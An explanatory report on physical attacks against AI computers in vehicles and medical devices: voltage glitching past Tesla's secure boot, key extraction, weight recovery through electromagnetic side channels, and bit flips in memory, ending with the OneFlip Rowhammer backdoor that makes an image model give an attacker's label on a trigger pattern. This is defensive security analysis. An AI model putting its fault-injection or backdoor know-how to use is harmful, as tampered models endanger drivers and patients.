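# Physical attacks on AI hardware in vehicles and medical devices, and what trusted platform modules can do about them

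## The computers that run AI in vehicles and medical devices, and who can touch them

Many cars, medical devices and robots contain a computer that runs a trained AI model without first sending its data to a distant server. In a car, the model turns camera images into a planned path, and in an endoscopy room, it marks suspected growths on a video screen. A model consists of a program and its weights, the stored numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who can change the program, the weights or the incoming data can affect the people who depend on the product.

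A physical attack is carried out by someone who can touch the computer, open it or connect equipment to it, whether for a few minutes or for as long as they own it. One common defence in office computers is the trusted platform module (TPM), a small standardised security processor that stores secret keys and records which software the machine started. Tesla has put a TPM in its cars to protect the key that identifies each car. How much a TPM helps in a product kept in its owner's garage depends first on what is inside the product and who can reach it.

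### From camera to brake

*An Exposure-Time-Aligned Primary-Path Architecture for Autonomous-Driving ECUs* (Saito, Hagura and colleagues, 2026) describes a production driving computer from Sony Honda Mobility. The computer takes in pictures from cameras on all sides of the car, distances from a LiDAR (a laser scanner) and five radars, and satellite positions. A camera delivers a picture every 33 milliseconds, and wiring carries it to a main chip. This is a system-on-chip, which combines different kinds of processor, in this case an ordinary processor and an AI accelerator, a unit built to run models quickly. All makers of autonomous vehicles use systems-on-chip for vision, according to the review *Real-time Object Detection and Associated Hardware Accelerators Targeting Autonomous Vehicles* (2025).

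One model on the accelerator combines the camera, LiDAR and radar data into a map of objects and lanes. Another plans a path of 50 points covering the next five seconds, and a separate motion controller turns that path into steering and braking. Saito and colleagues measured an average of 296 milliseconds from the camera shutter to the finished path, during which a car at 100 km/h travels about eight metres. They tested stationary and defined scenarios, and busy traffic could increase the delay. Two of the computer's four main chips are general-purpose, with 24 GB of memory each, and the other two only run models.

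An attacker can reach this chain at every step, often without going near the main chip. The camera registers whatever light falls on it, so tampering can begin outside the car. An attacker could also fit an interposer, a small circuit that reads or changes what two parts send each other, into the wiring behind the camera. An interposer that only delayed pictures might disrupt later programs. Saito and colleagues did not test this, but when they ran their system without locking the camera and LiDAR to a common clock, some later programs overran and others stopped before finishing.

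For *Glitching AP4*, Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues took apart the computer behind Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system and found the memory and storage in separate packages around two custom main chips. Storage keeps the software while the power is off, and memory holds the current pictures and the running model. A person with the board on a bench can try to read or alter either one. The main chips are harder to get into. Attackers use fault injection, which disturbs a chip (through its supply voltage, say) so that it makes an error, or side channels, which leak information through the chip's power use, radiation or timing. Commands reach the steering and brakes over the CAN bus, the shared wiring on which a vehicle's control units exchange messages. Much of that wiring lies outside the computer's case.

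Sony Honda's design runs two planning methods side by side. When the newer one strays from the route or the traffic rules, the software uses the older one's lane choice instead. This guards against planning mistakes but probably does much less against tampering, because both methods use the same perception model on the same chip, and a change there would affect both.

### From endoscope to monitor

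Some AI systems only display information and leave the action to a person. *An AUTOSAR-Aligned Architectural Study of Vulnerabilities in Automotive SoC Software* (Basu, 2025) describes an example in a car. The camera sends a picture through an image processor to an AI module, which detects that a nearby vehicle has slowed, and a graphics module then draws a warning for the driver.

Much medical AI works this way. GI Genius, a device from Cosmo Artificial Intelligence, helps doctors find polyps during a colonoscopy. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2024) cleared a version built around an NVIDIA computer kit that supplies the motherboard, processors and memory. The device sits between the endoscope's video processor and the monitor. Video enters by one cable and leaves by another 29 millionths of a second later. When the model detects a suspected lesion, the device plays a short sound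 and shows a green square over the picture, and the doctor in effect serves as the actuator by responding by hand.

An attacker could therefore reach the video cables on either side, the board and storage inside the case, or the ports on the outside. Tampering might be hard to notice. In Cosmo's own tests on 338 polyps, an untouched unit failed to mark about 40% of the frames that showed a lesion, so a doctor could not infer much about tampering from a missing square.

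The network and USB ports have also become more accessible. Until recently, only the manufacturer used them, for servicing. The version that the FDA (2026) cleared in May opens them to users and authorised third parties, so that non-medical programs such as reporting tools can run in the background and exchange data with other equipment. Cosmo keeps sole control over which programs are available, and it verified that outside connections cannot control or modify the polyp detector. Those tests cover software reached through the ports, so they do not show what someone could do with the case open.

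Other medical products control moving equipment. Surgical Robotics Technology reports that Moon Surgical's ScoPilot software runs on the company's surgical robot and steers a laparoscope, the camera used in keyhole surgery, to follow the tip of the surgeon's instrument. In diabetes care, a sensor under the skin measures glucose, an algorithm calculates a dose and a pump delivers insulin. Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025), in *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*, note that the automated pumps then on the market did not yet use machine learning, though they expect pumps to use it soon. They also distinguish products that come with the maker's hardware, like GI Genius, from software-only products, which run on a general-purpose computer or the patient's own phone that the manufacturer does not choose.

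### The checks at start-up

Manufacturers defend against altered software mainly by having the computer run a series of checks each time it starts. According to Kühnapfel and colleagues' reconstruction, Tesla's Autopilot computer includes an example of each part of this series.

A hash is a short number computed from a file, and in practice nobody can make a different file with the same hash. The Autopilot's flash storage holds a table of contents with the hashes of other files, so if someone swaps one of those files, its hash no longer matches the table.

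A key is a secret number that locks or unlocks data. Tesla encrypts the weights it sends to its cars, so the downloaded file is unreadable without the right key. Keys also come in pairs, with a private key that the owner keeps and a public key that anyone may have. A manufacturer can use its private key to compute a digital signature over a file's hash, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature is genuine and the file is unchanged. Each firmware file on the Autopilot computer carries its hash and a signature.

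A computer needs the manufacturer's real public key to check a signature. An attacker who replaced that key with their own could get the computer to accept forged software. The chain of checks therefore needs a starting point that nothing else checks, called the root of trust. In the Autopilot computer, this is a small start-up program fixed in the chip, together with the hash of Tesla's root certificate, which contains the top-level public key. The certificate is in ordinary flash storage, where someone with the right tools could replace it, but the replacement would not match the hash.

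In secure boot, each program runs only if its signature is valid. The fixed program reads the certificate, compares its hash, follows a chain of signatures down to the first loader and starts it. That loader checks the next one, and so on until the operating system runs. Tesla's previous computer worked the same way, with a security subsystem that verified all later software (Keysight, 2024). Secure boot works only if the chip makes these comparisons correctly. Kühnapfel and colleagues made it fail by fault injection. *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier attack of the same kind on an Nvidia chip used in Tesla's Autopilot and in Mercedes-Benz infotainment systems.

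### Who has the device, and for how long

People who tamper with these products want quite different things, and the time they have matters as much as their skill.

| Person | What they want | Time with the device |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | A feature the manufacturer has locked | Years |
| Patient | Treatment the approved product does not offer | Years, often worn on the body |
| Thief | The product, its parts or the data in it | Minutes at first, then no limit |
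| Repairer | A working product without the manufacturer's help | Hours or days, with tools |
| Hospital staff | Usually convenience, occasionally data or harm | Minutes at a time, over years |
| Buyer of used equipment | Passwords and records left inside | No limit |
| Supplier | A hidden change in the units it ships | Days or weeks, before delivery |

In the largest recent case, owners tampered with their own cars. In October 2026 police in Seoul booked 80 people for switching on Tesla's Full Self-Driving feature with unauthorised devices, and seized 21 of the devices, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Police book 80 people for illegally activating Tesla’s Full Self-Driving mode*. Only about a fifth of the Teslas on Korean roads may legally use the feature. According to Tom's Hardware's *South Korea clamps down on Tesla drivers*, the devices plug into the CAN bus and get around a regional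 lock, which works because Tesla builds the same computer into every car. If these accounts are right, the owners needed no forged software. Owners also traded tips on keeping the activation out of the car's records. Since April, Tesla has been detecting such devices remotely and disabling the feature in those cars.

Patients who modify their insulin equipment are harder to classify as attackers. Since 2015 people with type 1 diabetes have connected commercial sensors and pumps through open-source dosing software, partly because approved systems were expensive, closed or slow to arrive. At least 3,262 people had reported using such systems by March 2024, and *Examining the Emotional and Physical Health Impact* puts the estimate above 10,000. In 2019 one patient survived an accidental insulin overdose, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *A diabetes patient hurt by a do-it-yourself pancreas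 prompts an FDA warning* (2019). The FDA warned that unauthorised systems could give inaccurate readings or unsafe doses. The evidence since is more favourable. *Open-source automated insulin delivery shows comparable glycemic outcomes*, a retrospective study of children in routine care, found blood sugar control similar to that of a commercial system.

In 2023, researchers at TU Berlin attacked the processor of Tesla's infotainment computer. According to Hackaday's *Jailbreaking Tesla Infotainment Systems* (2023), an attacker could use the technique to read the owner's encrypted personal data. An independent mechanic could use it to extract the TPM-protected key that Tesla uses to recognise the car, and then move the car's identity to a replacement computer without Tesla's help. That second ability would presumably also be useful to a thief with a stolen computer.

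Hospital devices are hard to secure because so many people handle them. Hyde (2023), in *Medical Devices*, lists patients, carers, medical staff, IT administrators and service technicians as users of one device, each with different permissions, and warns of flaws that would open a technician's calibration settings to everybody else. The risk continues after a hospital sells a device. For *Security Implications from Improper De-acquisition of Medical Infusion Pumps* (2023), researchers at the security firm Rapid7 took apart used infusion pumps, which deliver fluids and drugs into a patient. Eight of the 13 still held sensitive information, mostly Wi-Fi passwords that probably still worked, The Record reported. In *Compromising a Hospital Network for £118 (Plus Postage & Packaging)*, Lewis (2019) recovered a real hospital's wireless key and the login for its pump server from one pump bought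 on eBay. An attacker would buy such a pump to get into the hospital's network.

Suppliers are a concern more because they have the opportunity to tamper with hardware than because of known incidents. GI Genius has a developer in Dublin, a manufacturer in Rome and a computer kit from NVIDIA, and every firm in such a chain handles parts before the hospital first inspects the device. Nothing suggests that any of these companies has misused its position.

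Far fewer people get this kind of access in a data centre, where the operator owns the machines, locks the room and can remove a suspicious server. Insiders are still a risk, but they work under observation. The person who has a car or pump longest may be the one the manufacturer's restrictions are meant to stop. That person can fail thousands of times in private, ruin a few second-hand units while learning, and publish a method that works on every copy of the device. Long service lives add to the problem. Hyde points out that medical devices often need support for longer than the three to five years usual for consumer electronics, which leaves old software in use. Fu, in *What Vehicle Security Can Learn from Medical Device Security*, says cars have the same long lifetimes and complex supply chains, and notes that of the two, only medical device security is written into US statute.

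### Secure is not the same as safe

*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the traditional distinction between safety, which concerns random faults and accidents, and security, which concerns deliberate attacks. The two converge in machines that act on the world, since a forged sensor reading and an unlucky reflection can cause the same crash. Safety can also fail with no attacker involved, as when some diabetes devices did not deliver audible alerts through patients' smartphones. The FDA warned of these failures in February 2025, and the American Hospital Association (2025) relayed that some instances may have contributed to serious harm and death.

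Security measures can also cause this kind of harm. Secure boot responds to a bad signature by not starting the software. On a laptop, that may mean a lost afternoon. In Hyde's example, a battery-powered implant that simply stops means missed treatment and perhaps another operation. A product therefore needs a safe state, the condition it falls back to when it can no longer be trusted to work normally, and what counts as safe depends on the product. GI Genius has a by-pass in its video card that can send the endoscope picture to the monitor without going through the AI computer, so the doctor can carry on without the green squares. A car at motorway speed has no such easy fallback. Conversely, the open-source insulin users have equipment that is compromised by a manufacturer's standards, but many of them are apparently no worse off.

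Whether a TPM helps depends on which of these people has access to the computer. A TPM holds keys and records what software started. The Korean owners seem to have left the software unchanged. The used pumps also ran genuine software, so a TPM that released the Wi-Fi password to the hospital's pump would presumably release it to the same pump after the sale. A supplier may have altered the board before the TPM recorded anything. The Berlin researchers showed how to extract a key that a TPM was supposed to protect.

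## Getting past the start-up checks and reading out secrets

Secure boot works only if the chip performs its checks correctly, and an attacker with physical access to the chip can disrupt it during those checks. Other secrets are easier to extract because some manufacturers leave them in storage that anyone who opens the case can read. Model weights can also leak through the electromagnetic radiation a chip emits while running the model.

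### How one error lets a forged program through

A digital chip works in steps timed by a clock, which often ticks billions of times a second. During each step, electrical signals travel through a block of logic. At the next tick, registers (the chip's smallest storage units) store whatever values have arrived. Designers leave enough time for the slowest signal under normal conditions. If a signal arrives late, the register stores a wrong value and the chip continues with it.

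Fault injection deliberately causes errors in a chip's operation. Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2025) review the main methods in *Secure Machine Learning Hardware*. In a voltage glitch, the attacker lowers the chip's supply voltage for an instant. Transistors then switch more slowly, so some signals arrive too late for the clock tick. In a clock glitch, the attacker makes one tick come too early, with much the same result, and on a small processor this can make the chip skip an instruction. An electromagnetic pulse or a laser can flip stored bits directly. Both can be aimed more precisely than a voltage glitch, which affects everything on the same supply line, but a laser needs a clear view of the silicon and much more expensive equipment. Lee and colleagues point out that these weaknesses are inherent in how circuits work, so a manufacturer cannot simply remove them.

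Secure boot is a good target for fault injection because a signature check takes many thousands of operations and ends in a single yes or no. The chip compares two numbers, then jumps either to the code that starts the program or to the code that halts. If an injected error makes the chip skip the jump or store the wrong result of the comparison, the forged program runs. A longer key would not prevent this, because the attacker doesn't have to break the cryptography. The attacker also loses little when an attempt fails, since the chip only halts or restarts and they can try again.

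Designers can make the chip run the comparison twice, wait a random time before running it, or use a sensor to halt everything when the power supply dips. Each defense makes an attempt less likely to succeed, but how much that helps depends on how many attempts the attacker can make.

### The link that failed in Tesla's Autopilot

In December 2023 a team from TU Berlin presented a voltage glitch on Hardware 3, an earlier Autopilot computer, at the congress of the Chaos Computer Club (CCC), a German hackers' association. The team had spent several months tuning its electronics, according to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2024). Keysight, which sells equipment for this kind of testing and so has some interest in the conclusion, called the method the most basic form of fault injection and was surprised that the chip had no protection. Kühnapfel and colleagues then found no new defence in Hardware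 4, which Tesla introduced in 2023, and mostly the same attack worked.

Most links in the start-up chain are signature checks, but the first only compares the hash of the root certificate in storage with the hash fixed in the chip. Every later link depends on this comparison.

Kühnapfel and colleagues replaced Tesla's root certificate with their own and signed everything beneath it with their own keys. They then disturbed the power supply of the chip's security processor as it compared the hashes. Most attempts failed, but when one succeeded, the chip accepted the forged certificate as Tesla's. Every later check then passed because the forged signatures matched the forged certificate. The computer started a recovery version of Linux that let the researchers log in.

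On one chip, they made 60,083 attempts and succeeded 292 times, or about once in 206 attempts. Their equipment made 33 attempts a second, so they succeeded roughly every six seconds, and the whole run took half an hour. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.00486)ⁿ, which is about 99% for 1,000 attempts, or half a minute.

The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much the usual defences would slow the attack. If the chip had forced a one-minute wait after each failure, the average time to a success would rise to about three and a half hours, and an owner could leave the attack running overnight. If the chip had made the comparison twice and the attacker had needed two independent errors, each as likely as the one measured, the odds would fall to about one in 42,000. At 33 attempts a second, a success would still take only about 21 minutes on average. A random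 wait before each comparison would make both errors rarer, so a designer probably needs to combine several defences.

These figures leave out the preparation. The researchers had to take components off the board, and the attack might need retuning for another chip of the same design. This is not feasible on a parked car in a few minutes, but an owner, a laboratory or the buyer of a wrecked car's computer would have the time.

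Fault injection can also be a one-off laboratory step that uncovers a flaw other people can then exploit without it. CCC's *Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain*, a talk given at the same congress in December 2025, describes such a case. The speaker wanted to rescue a headset whose maker had switched off its activation servers. The headset contains the Tegra X2, the Nvidia chip that Bittner and colleagues attacked in 2021. The speaker used fault injection on a development board to read out the start-up program fixed in the chip, then studied the program and found a mistake in its USB recovery mode. The program cannot be patched, so the flaw affects every Tegra X2, and the speaker also demonstrated it on the Autopilot 2 and 2.5 computers.

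### Which keys came out

Once Kühnapfel and colleagues were running their own software on the Autopilot computer, they looked for keys in the memory that software can read. What they found depended on how Tesla had handled each key.

| Key | What it is for | Result on Hardware 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Board key | Proves to Tesla's servers which computer is calling | Exposed |
| Weight encryption key | Unlocks the model weights Tesla sends to the car | Exposed |
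| Storage key | Encrypts the computer's main storage | Possibly exposed (the researchers add a question mark) |
| The chip's root key | Other keys derive from it | Apparently safe |
| The chip's own encryption and authentication keys | Protect other keys and data on the chip | Apparently safe |

The safe keys stayed in key slots, which are small stores inside the chip's encryption engine. Software can have the engine encrypt or decrypt something with the key in a slot, but it cannot read the key. An attacker who controls the software can presumably still use such a key while they have the chip, but they cannot copy it for use elsewhere. The board key lacked this protection because the security processor generated it and then kept it in ordinary memory.

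Tesla protected the model weights carefully, but an attacker can still extract the key that encrypts them. Tesla's servers encrypt and sign this key before sending it, and the car's computer decrypts the weights only inside a protected area of the AI accelerator's memory, which the decrypted weights never leave. However, a second processor on the chip, which handles safety functions, first decrypts the key and holds it in its own memory. Someone who reads the key there can decrypt the downloaded weights on another machine. Kühnapfel and colleagues recommend using key slots wherever possible, and a slot would probably have been enough to protect this key.

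The team had earlier attacked Tesla's infotainment computer, which keeps its identity key in a TPM. *Jailbreaking an Electric Vehicle in 2023* (Werling, Kühnapfel and colleagues, 2023) gives reasons for such an attack, including curiosity, replacing the software and switching on features that Tesla sells separately.

### The people the locks keep out

Some people want to get past these checks for the sake of public safety. In their 2023 abstract for CCC, the Berlin researchers accepted that the Autopilot's security protects Tesla's code and models from competitors, but added that it also keeps outsiders from camera recordings and sensor data that could help explain crashes. Kühnapfel and colleagues later made the same point about independent testers, who might look for privacy violations or weaknesses in the driving models, and warned that opportunities for this kind of analysis are shrinking.

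Reading out a car's storage can recover evidence about a fatal crash. On 25 April 2019, a driver using Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, bent down to look for his phone. His Tesla went through an intersection at about 100 km/h, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Within moments the car uploaded a record of what its cameras had detected and marked its own copy for deletion. For years Tesla said it did not have the record. In 2024 the plaintiffs' lawyers turned to a hacker known as greentheonly, who has also supplied the Berlin team with hardware. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that he found the key data within minutes in a copy of the Autopilot computer's storage. Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along.

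Both sides relied on the recovered record at the trial. Tesla argued that it showed an attentive driver would have had time to react. The plaintiffs argued that the car had detected a pedestrian about 35 metres away and still planned a path through the spot where the couple stood. The jury held Tesla 33% responsible and awarded $243 million. The judge found insufficient evidence that Tesla had withheld the record on purpose, but she ordered the company to pay the cost of recovering it. Tesla complained afterwards that the lawyers had used the missing data to mislead the jury, according to Fortune (2025). The judge let the verdict stand in February, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) described Tesla's appeal as of November.

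This case is an imperfect example of locks obstructing an investigation, because Tesla agreed to terms under which the hacker could read the computer, and he did not need to defeat secure boot. But early Autopilot computers did not encrypt their storage, and later ones do. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla had also tightened access to crash data, and that he could not recover the record if the same accident happened today. The plaintiffs would then have had to rely on Tesla's account.

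There are still good reasons for the locks. The cameras record people, and Keysight notes that the Berlin team recovered video from the Hardware 3 computer showing drivers behaving oddly. A thief or a scrapyard customer with the same equipment could do that too. A driver facing charges has a motive to edit the crash record, so a computer that anyone can rewrite makes poor evidence. Someone could also install altered driving software and use it on a public road.

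Most of these concerns are about changing the computer, but investigators mainly need to read it. A manufacturer could give a court a signed copy of the stored data without changing secure boot. The privacy objection would still apply, though a court can limit who sees a recording. The harder problem is that investigators would depend on the manufacturer to find the data and hand it over, and that went wrong in Florida.

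### Secrets that needed no glitch

An attacker can read secrets from some infusion pumps with little effort. When Rapid7 took apart 13 resold pumps of three makes, its researchers needed no fault injection, and their tools cost less than a few hundred dollars. One model stored the hospital's Wi-Fi password as plain text on a removable memory card. In later software, the manufacturer had already moved the password to a chip on the circuit board, but the researchers read it from there too, since such a move adds only an hour or two to the time an attacker needs.

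Besides the eight pumps with Wi-Fi keys, one held a username and password for a hospital's Windows accounts. The researchers did not try the keys, but they looked up the network names in a public database of Wi-Fi networks and found that the medical organisations were all still using those networks. Old keys tend to stay valid because a new key has to be set on every device in the building, which hospitals usually avoid doing when they replace equipment.

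Wiping the pumps before sale would have been enough to prevent this, though better hardware would also have helped. One manufacturer had published a wiping procedure, which the researchers confirmed worked. Another gave its instructions only to customers with a support contract, and for the third make the researchers found no single complete procedure. Rapid7's *Poorly Purged Medical Devices Present Security Concerns After Sale on Secondary Market* recommends that hospitals name someone responsible for each device from its arrival to its resale, and that leases specify how data will be erased.

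A more recent case is Medtronic's MyCareLink monitor, which sits in the home of someone with an implanted heart device and passes the device's data to the clinic. *Medtronic MyCareLink Patient Monitor* (2025), a July advisory from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes three flaws. Among them, the monitor did not encrypt its internal storage, so anyone holding it could read and change files, and it had a built-in account with an empty password. CISA's earlier advisory on the same product, *Medtronic MyCareLink 24950 Patient Monitor* (2018), had warned that someone with physical access could extract the credentials each unit uses to upload data and then upload false readings.

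Medtronic (2025) began sending out fixes that June and released the last of them by May 2026. It has seen no malicious use and rules out direct harm to patients. That seems reasonable for a device that only relays data, although false readings could still mislead a clinician. Until the fixes arrived, Medtronic relied mainly on physical protection, asking patients to keep hold of their monitors and to accept them only from a healthcare provider or the company.

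The same kind of weakness had far more serious consequences in Baxter's Life2000 ventilator. Baxter found through its own testing that someone with access to an unattended machine could change the therapy settings. According to FDA's *Recall Alert*, the company told customers in April 2025 to stop using the ventilator and withdrew it permanently. The FDA put the recall in its most serious class because a changed setting could interfere with a patient's breathing. Baxter had no reports of injuries or deaths. The recall covered 4,881 ventilators and compressors, according to Arnett in the trade magazine 24x7, and home patients had to find another device and another supplier. Concerns about investigators' access should be weighed against cases like this one, in which patients lost a device because it lacked adequate protection.

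Encrypting the storage would fix most of what Rapid7 and CISA describe, but it does not protect memory. A running computer has to decrypt what it uses, so unless its memory is encrypted too, it holds programs, passwords and weights there in plaintext. Lee and colleagues describe two ways to get at them. Memory chips keep their contents briefly after the power goes off, so an attacker can restart the machine abnormally, or move the chips to another machine, and read what remains. An attacker can also tap the wiring between memory and processor. Designs that put the memory in the same package as the processor prevent such tapping.

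### Working out the weights from radiation

Weights can leak even if they arrive encrypted, the key stays in a slot, and the decrypted weights stay inside the chip. When the chip multiplies by the weights, its switching transistors draw current, and the changing current emits electromagnetic radiation. The strength of the signal depends slightly on the numbers being multiplied. In *BarraCUDA*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) used this side channel to recover weights from graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models.

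A neural network spends most of its time on weighted sums. The chip cannot compute a long sum in one go, so it builds the sum up in a register:

s₍ⱼ₎ = s₍ⱼ₋₁₎ + wⱼ · xⱼ

Here xⱼ is an input the attacker knows, wⱼ is the secret weight, and s₍ⱼ₋₁₎ is the running total so far. When the new total overwrites the old one, some of the register's bits flip, and more flips mean a slightly stronger signal. For every possible value of wⱼ, the attacker works out how many bits would flip, then compares these predictions with the measurements.

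A small example shows why one measurement is not enough. Suppose the register holds 5 (0101 in binary) and the input is 3. A weight of 2 gives a new total of 11 (1011), and a weight of 3 gives 14 (1110). Both flip three bits, so this measurement can't distinguish them. With an input of 1, a weight of 2 gives 7 (0111) and flips one bit, while a weight of 3 gives 8 (1000) and flips three. Over many inputs, only the correct guess keeps predicting the signal. In practice, hundreds of other calculations run at the same time and add noise that hides the difference, so the attacker needs a very large number of measurements and picks the guess whose predictions correlate best with them.

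Working through the partial sums also keeps the number of guesses manageable. Horvath and colleagues had about 35,000 candidates for each 16-bit weight, so guessing two weights at once would mean more than a billion combinations.

They tested two of Nvidia's Jetson boards, small computers that manufacturers build into robots, cameras and vehicles. The attacker in their experiment could open the device, knew the structure of the model and had an identical board to practise on. They recovered 9,564 parameters from two layers of EfficientNet, a widely used image-recognition network, on the older board, and 316 parameters from a single layer on the newer one. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey, reports that the attack on the older board took around 15 million measurements over ten days. After that, each weight took five or six minutes of computing.

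The researchers lacked the means to recover a complete model, which has millions of weights. At six minutes each, a million weights would take one machine more than eleven years. But the work is easy to divide, and a thousand machines would finish in about four days, so Horvath and colleagues think a well-funded company or state could do it. The newer board posed a further obstacle, because the deeper layers mix four weights into each partial sum, which leaves more than four billion combinations to test.

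The method has improved quickly. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) attacked the units that newer GPUs use to multiply matrices, which the earlier work had not touched. They predicted the combined signal of all the calculations that use the same weight at the same moment, rather than just one of them, and combined several moments at which that weight appears. They recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small network, typically with a few hundred thousand measurements or fewer per weight, and in one example with about 10,000. The attack required them to choose the inputs and set most of them to zero, which is possible on a bench but harder when the inputs have to come through a car's camera. The researchers say this approach does not work for language models.

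They also placed an antenna one metre from a desktop GPU running a small language model, with a pane of glass in between. After two million measurements, they ranked candidate values for one of the eight weights in a sum, assuming the attacker already knew the other seven. The correct value came first, fifth and twelfth in three tests with 5,106 candidates each. This shows that the signal carries that far, but the researchers do not yet consider the attack practical. A metal enclosure would stop it.

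Two details in the 2026 work matter for companies that build on other people's models. Many of these companies adapt a freely available model by training a small set of additional weights, so an attacker who has the public model needs to recover only the additions. The usual way of compressing weights into small whole numbers also reveals information. Because it scales each block of weights so that the largest takes the extreme value, an attacker who has worked out the block size knows before measuring anything that every block contains that value.

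Shielding does little against an attacker who has already opened the case. Shuffling the order of a chip's multiplications or mixing random numbers into the values it handles makes the measurements much harder to use, but it also slows the model down, which is a problem in a car that has a fraction of a second to plan its path. Nvidia acknowledged the earlier findings and advised its customers to prevent physical access. A data centre can do that, but the manufacturer of a car or a home robot can't, because the buyer has the device.

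### What a stolen copy is good for

For now, the Autopilot key is a far better route to a working model than radiation. The key opens the whole file at once, while the few thousand weights recovered from the first layers through radiation do not make a model that runs. A competitor might want the copy for its commercial value. Kühnapfel and colleagues, like *BarraCUDA*, also mention using a copy to prepare attacks on the model's judgement, which matters more for safety.

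An attacker who has only the product can show it pictures and see what it does, but one who has the weights can calculate how a small change to each pixel would shift the output, and use that to search for a change that turns a correct answer into a wrong one. Lee and colleagues note that a small amount of added noise can change a model's predictions dramatically. The search can run for weeks on a rented computer without using a car or leaving log entries for the manufacturer to detect.

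Cars with the same generation of Autopilot computer presumably run the same models, so a weakness found in one copy probably exists in every such car with the same software version. A new version may fix the weakness, and a stolen copy becomes less useful as cars are updated. Products whose models rarely change, including many medical devices, have less of this protection. Independent testers would search for weaknesses in much the same way in order to report them, so the locks hinder them too. An attacker with the weights can also work out which few of them a prediction depends on most, which helps if the attacker can change only a handful of bits in a running computer's memory.

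## Corrupting the model in memory while it runs

The start-up checks examine a model's file once. The computer then copies the weights into memory and uses that copy until it is switched off, which in a hospital may be weeks later. An attacker who changes the copy leaves the file, its hash and its signature intact, and a restart erases the evidence. A program on the same computer or an electromagnetic pulse from a coil held near the chip can make such a change.

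### What a flipped bit does to a weight

Many products store each weight as an 8-bit whole number to save space. The lower seven bits count 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64, and the top bit counts as −128. The number 5 is 00000101. If the top bit flips, it becomes 10000101, which is 5 − 128 = −123. If the lowest bit flips instead, 5 becomes 4.

To get the real weight, the program multiplies the whole number by a scale factor that many weights share. With a scale of 0.001, the flip from 5 to −123 turns a weight of 0.005 into −0.123. That is a large error for one weight, but the result stays within the range the format covers. An error in the scale factor is worse because it changes every weight that shares that factor.

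Other products store weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers, which work like scientific notation in powers of two. One bit holds the sign, five hold the exponent and ten hold the fraction. The weight 0.05 is about 1.6 × 2⁻⁵. Flipping the top exponent bit adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by 65,536 and gives about 3,276. The other fifteen flips do much less:

| Bit that flips in a weight of 0.05 | New value |
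|---|---|
| Top exponent bit | About 3,276 |
| Middle exponent bit | 0.8 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0.1 |
| Either of the other two exponent bits | 0.0002 or 0.0125 |
| Sign bit | −0.05 |
| Any of the ten fraction bits | Between 0.034 and 0.058 |

Only two of the sixteen flips more than double the weight. The others rarely change what the model does, because the model adds up hundreds of products to get each intermediate value, and a small error in one product barely changes the sum. A flip that shrinks a weight just removes one small term from that sum. An image classifier picks the label with the highest score, so a slightly wrong score matters only when two labels were nearly tied.

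An electromagnetic pulse usually corrupts many bits at once, and how much this harms a model depends heavily on its number format. Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026), in *The Weight of a Bit*, fired single pulses at a memory chip holding the weights of four image classifiers, each in four formats. The pulses corrupted a broadly similar share of bits in every format. The floating-point models lost almost all their accuracy, mainly because the damage often set every exponent bit to one, which is the code for "not a number". Any sum that includes such a value is also not a number. The 8-bit models held up best. VGG-11, a relatively large one, still put the right label first about 70% of the time.

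### One chosen bit

Whole-number weights resist random damage, but an attacker who can choose which bit to change needs to do very little damage. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025), presented at the USENIX Security conference, describes an attack called OneFlip that plants a backdoor in a model. The model works normally until a picture contains a pattern the attacker has prepared, and then gives the answer the attacker wants.

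Their method of flipping the bit, Rowhammer, needs no contact with the hardware. A memory chip stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells are packed in rows. A program that repeatedly reads the same rows can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows until a bit flips. Only some cells are weak enough to flip this way. Li and colleagues found 22,918 of them on two test machines, and the same cells still flipped after a restart.

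The attack targets the last layer of the model, where each weight connects one internal signal to the score of one label. In the researchers' example, a bit flip raises such a weight from 0.75 to 1.5. The signal is normally about 0.1, so the label's score rises by only 0.075 and almost no answers change. The attacker then computes a faint pattern that, added to any picture, raises the signal to 10. The altered weight then contributes 10 × 1.5 = 15 to the score, which is usually enough for the model to choose that label.

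Li and colleagues tried this on four models with 32-bit floating-point weights, including a classifier of German traffic signs and a vision transformer (a newer type of image model). On average, 99.6% of pictures with the pattern received the attacker's label, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 0.06 percentage points. Neither the pattern nor the flip alone worked more than about 14% of the time. Retraining the model changes its weights and spoils most of the prepared flips. But when the researchers also tried neighbouring bits of the same weights, the best combinations still succeeded about 99% of the time, so an ordinary model update may not remove the danger.

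The attacker needs a full copy of the weights, a program running on the same machine, memory with weak cells and a way to put the pattern in front of the camera. Li and colleagues rated the practical risk as low because the first two are hard to get. In a car, the key that Kühnapfel and colleagues extracted would let an attacker obtain the weights, but someone with full control of the computer, as they had, can replace the model without Rowhammer. OneFlip is more useful to an attacker whose program is allowed to run on the machine but not to modify the model. The outside programs that GI Genius now allows in the background fit that description, though nobody has shown that its memory is vulnerable.

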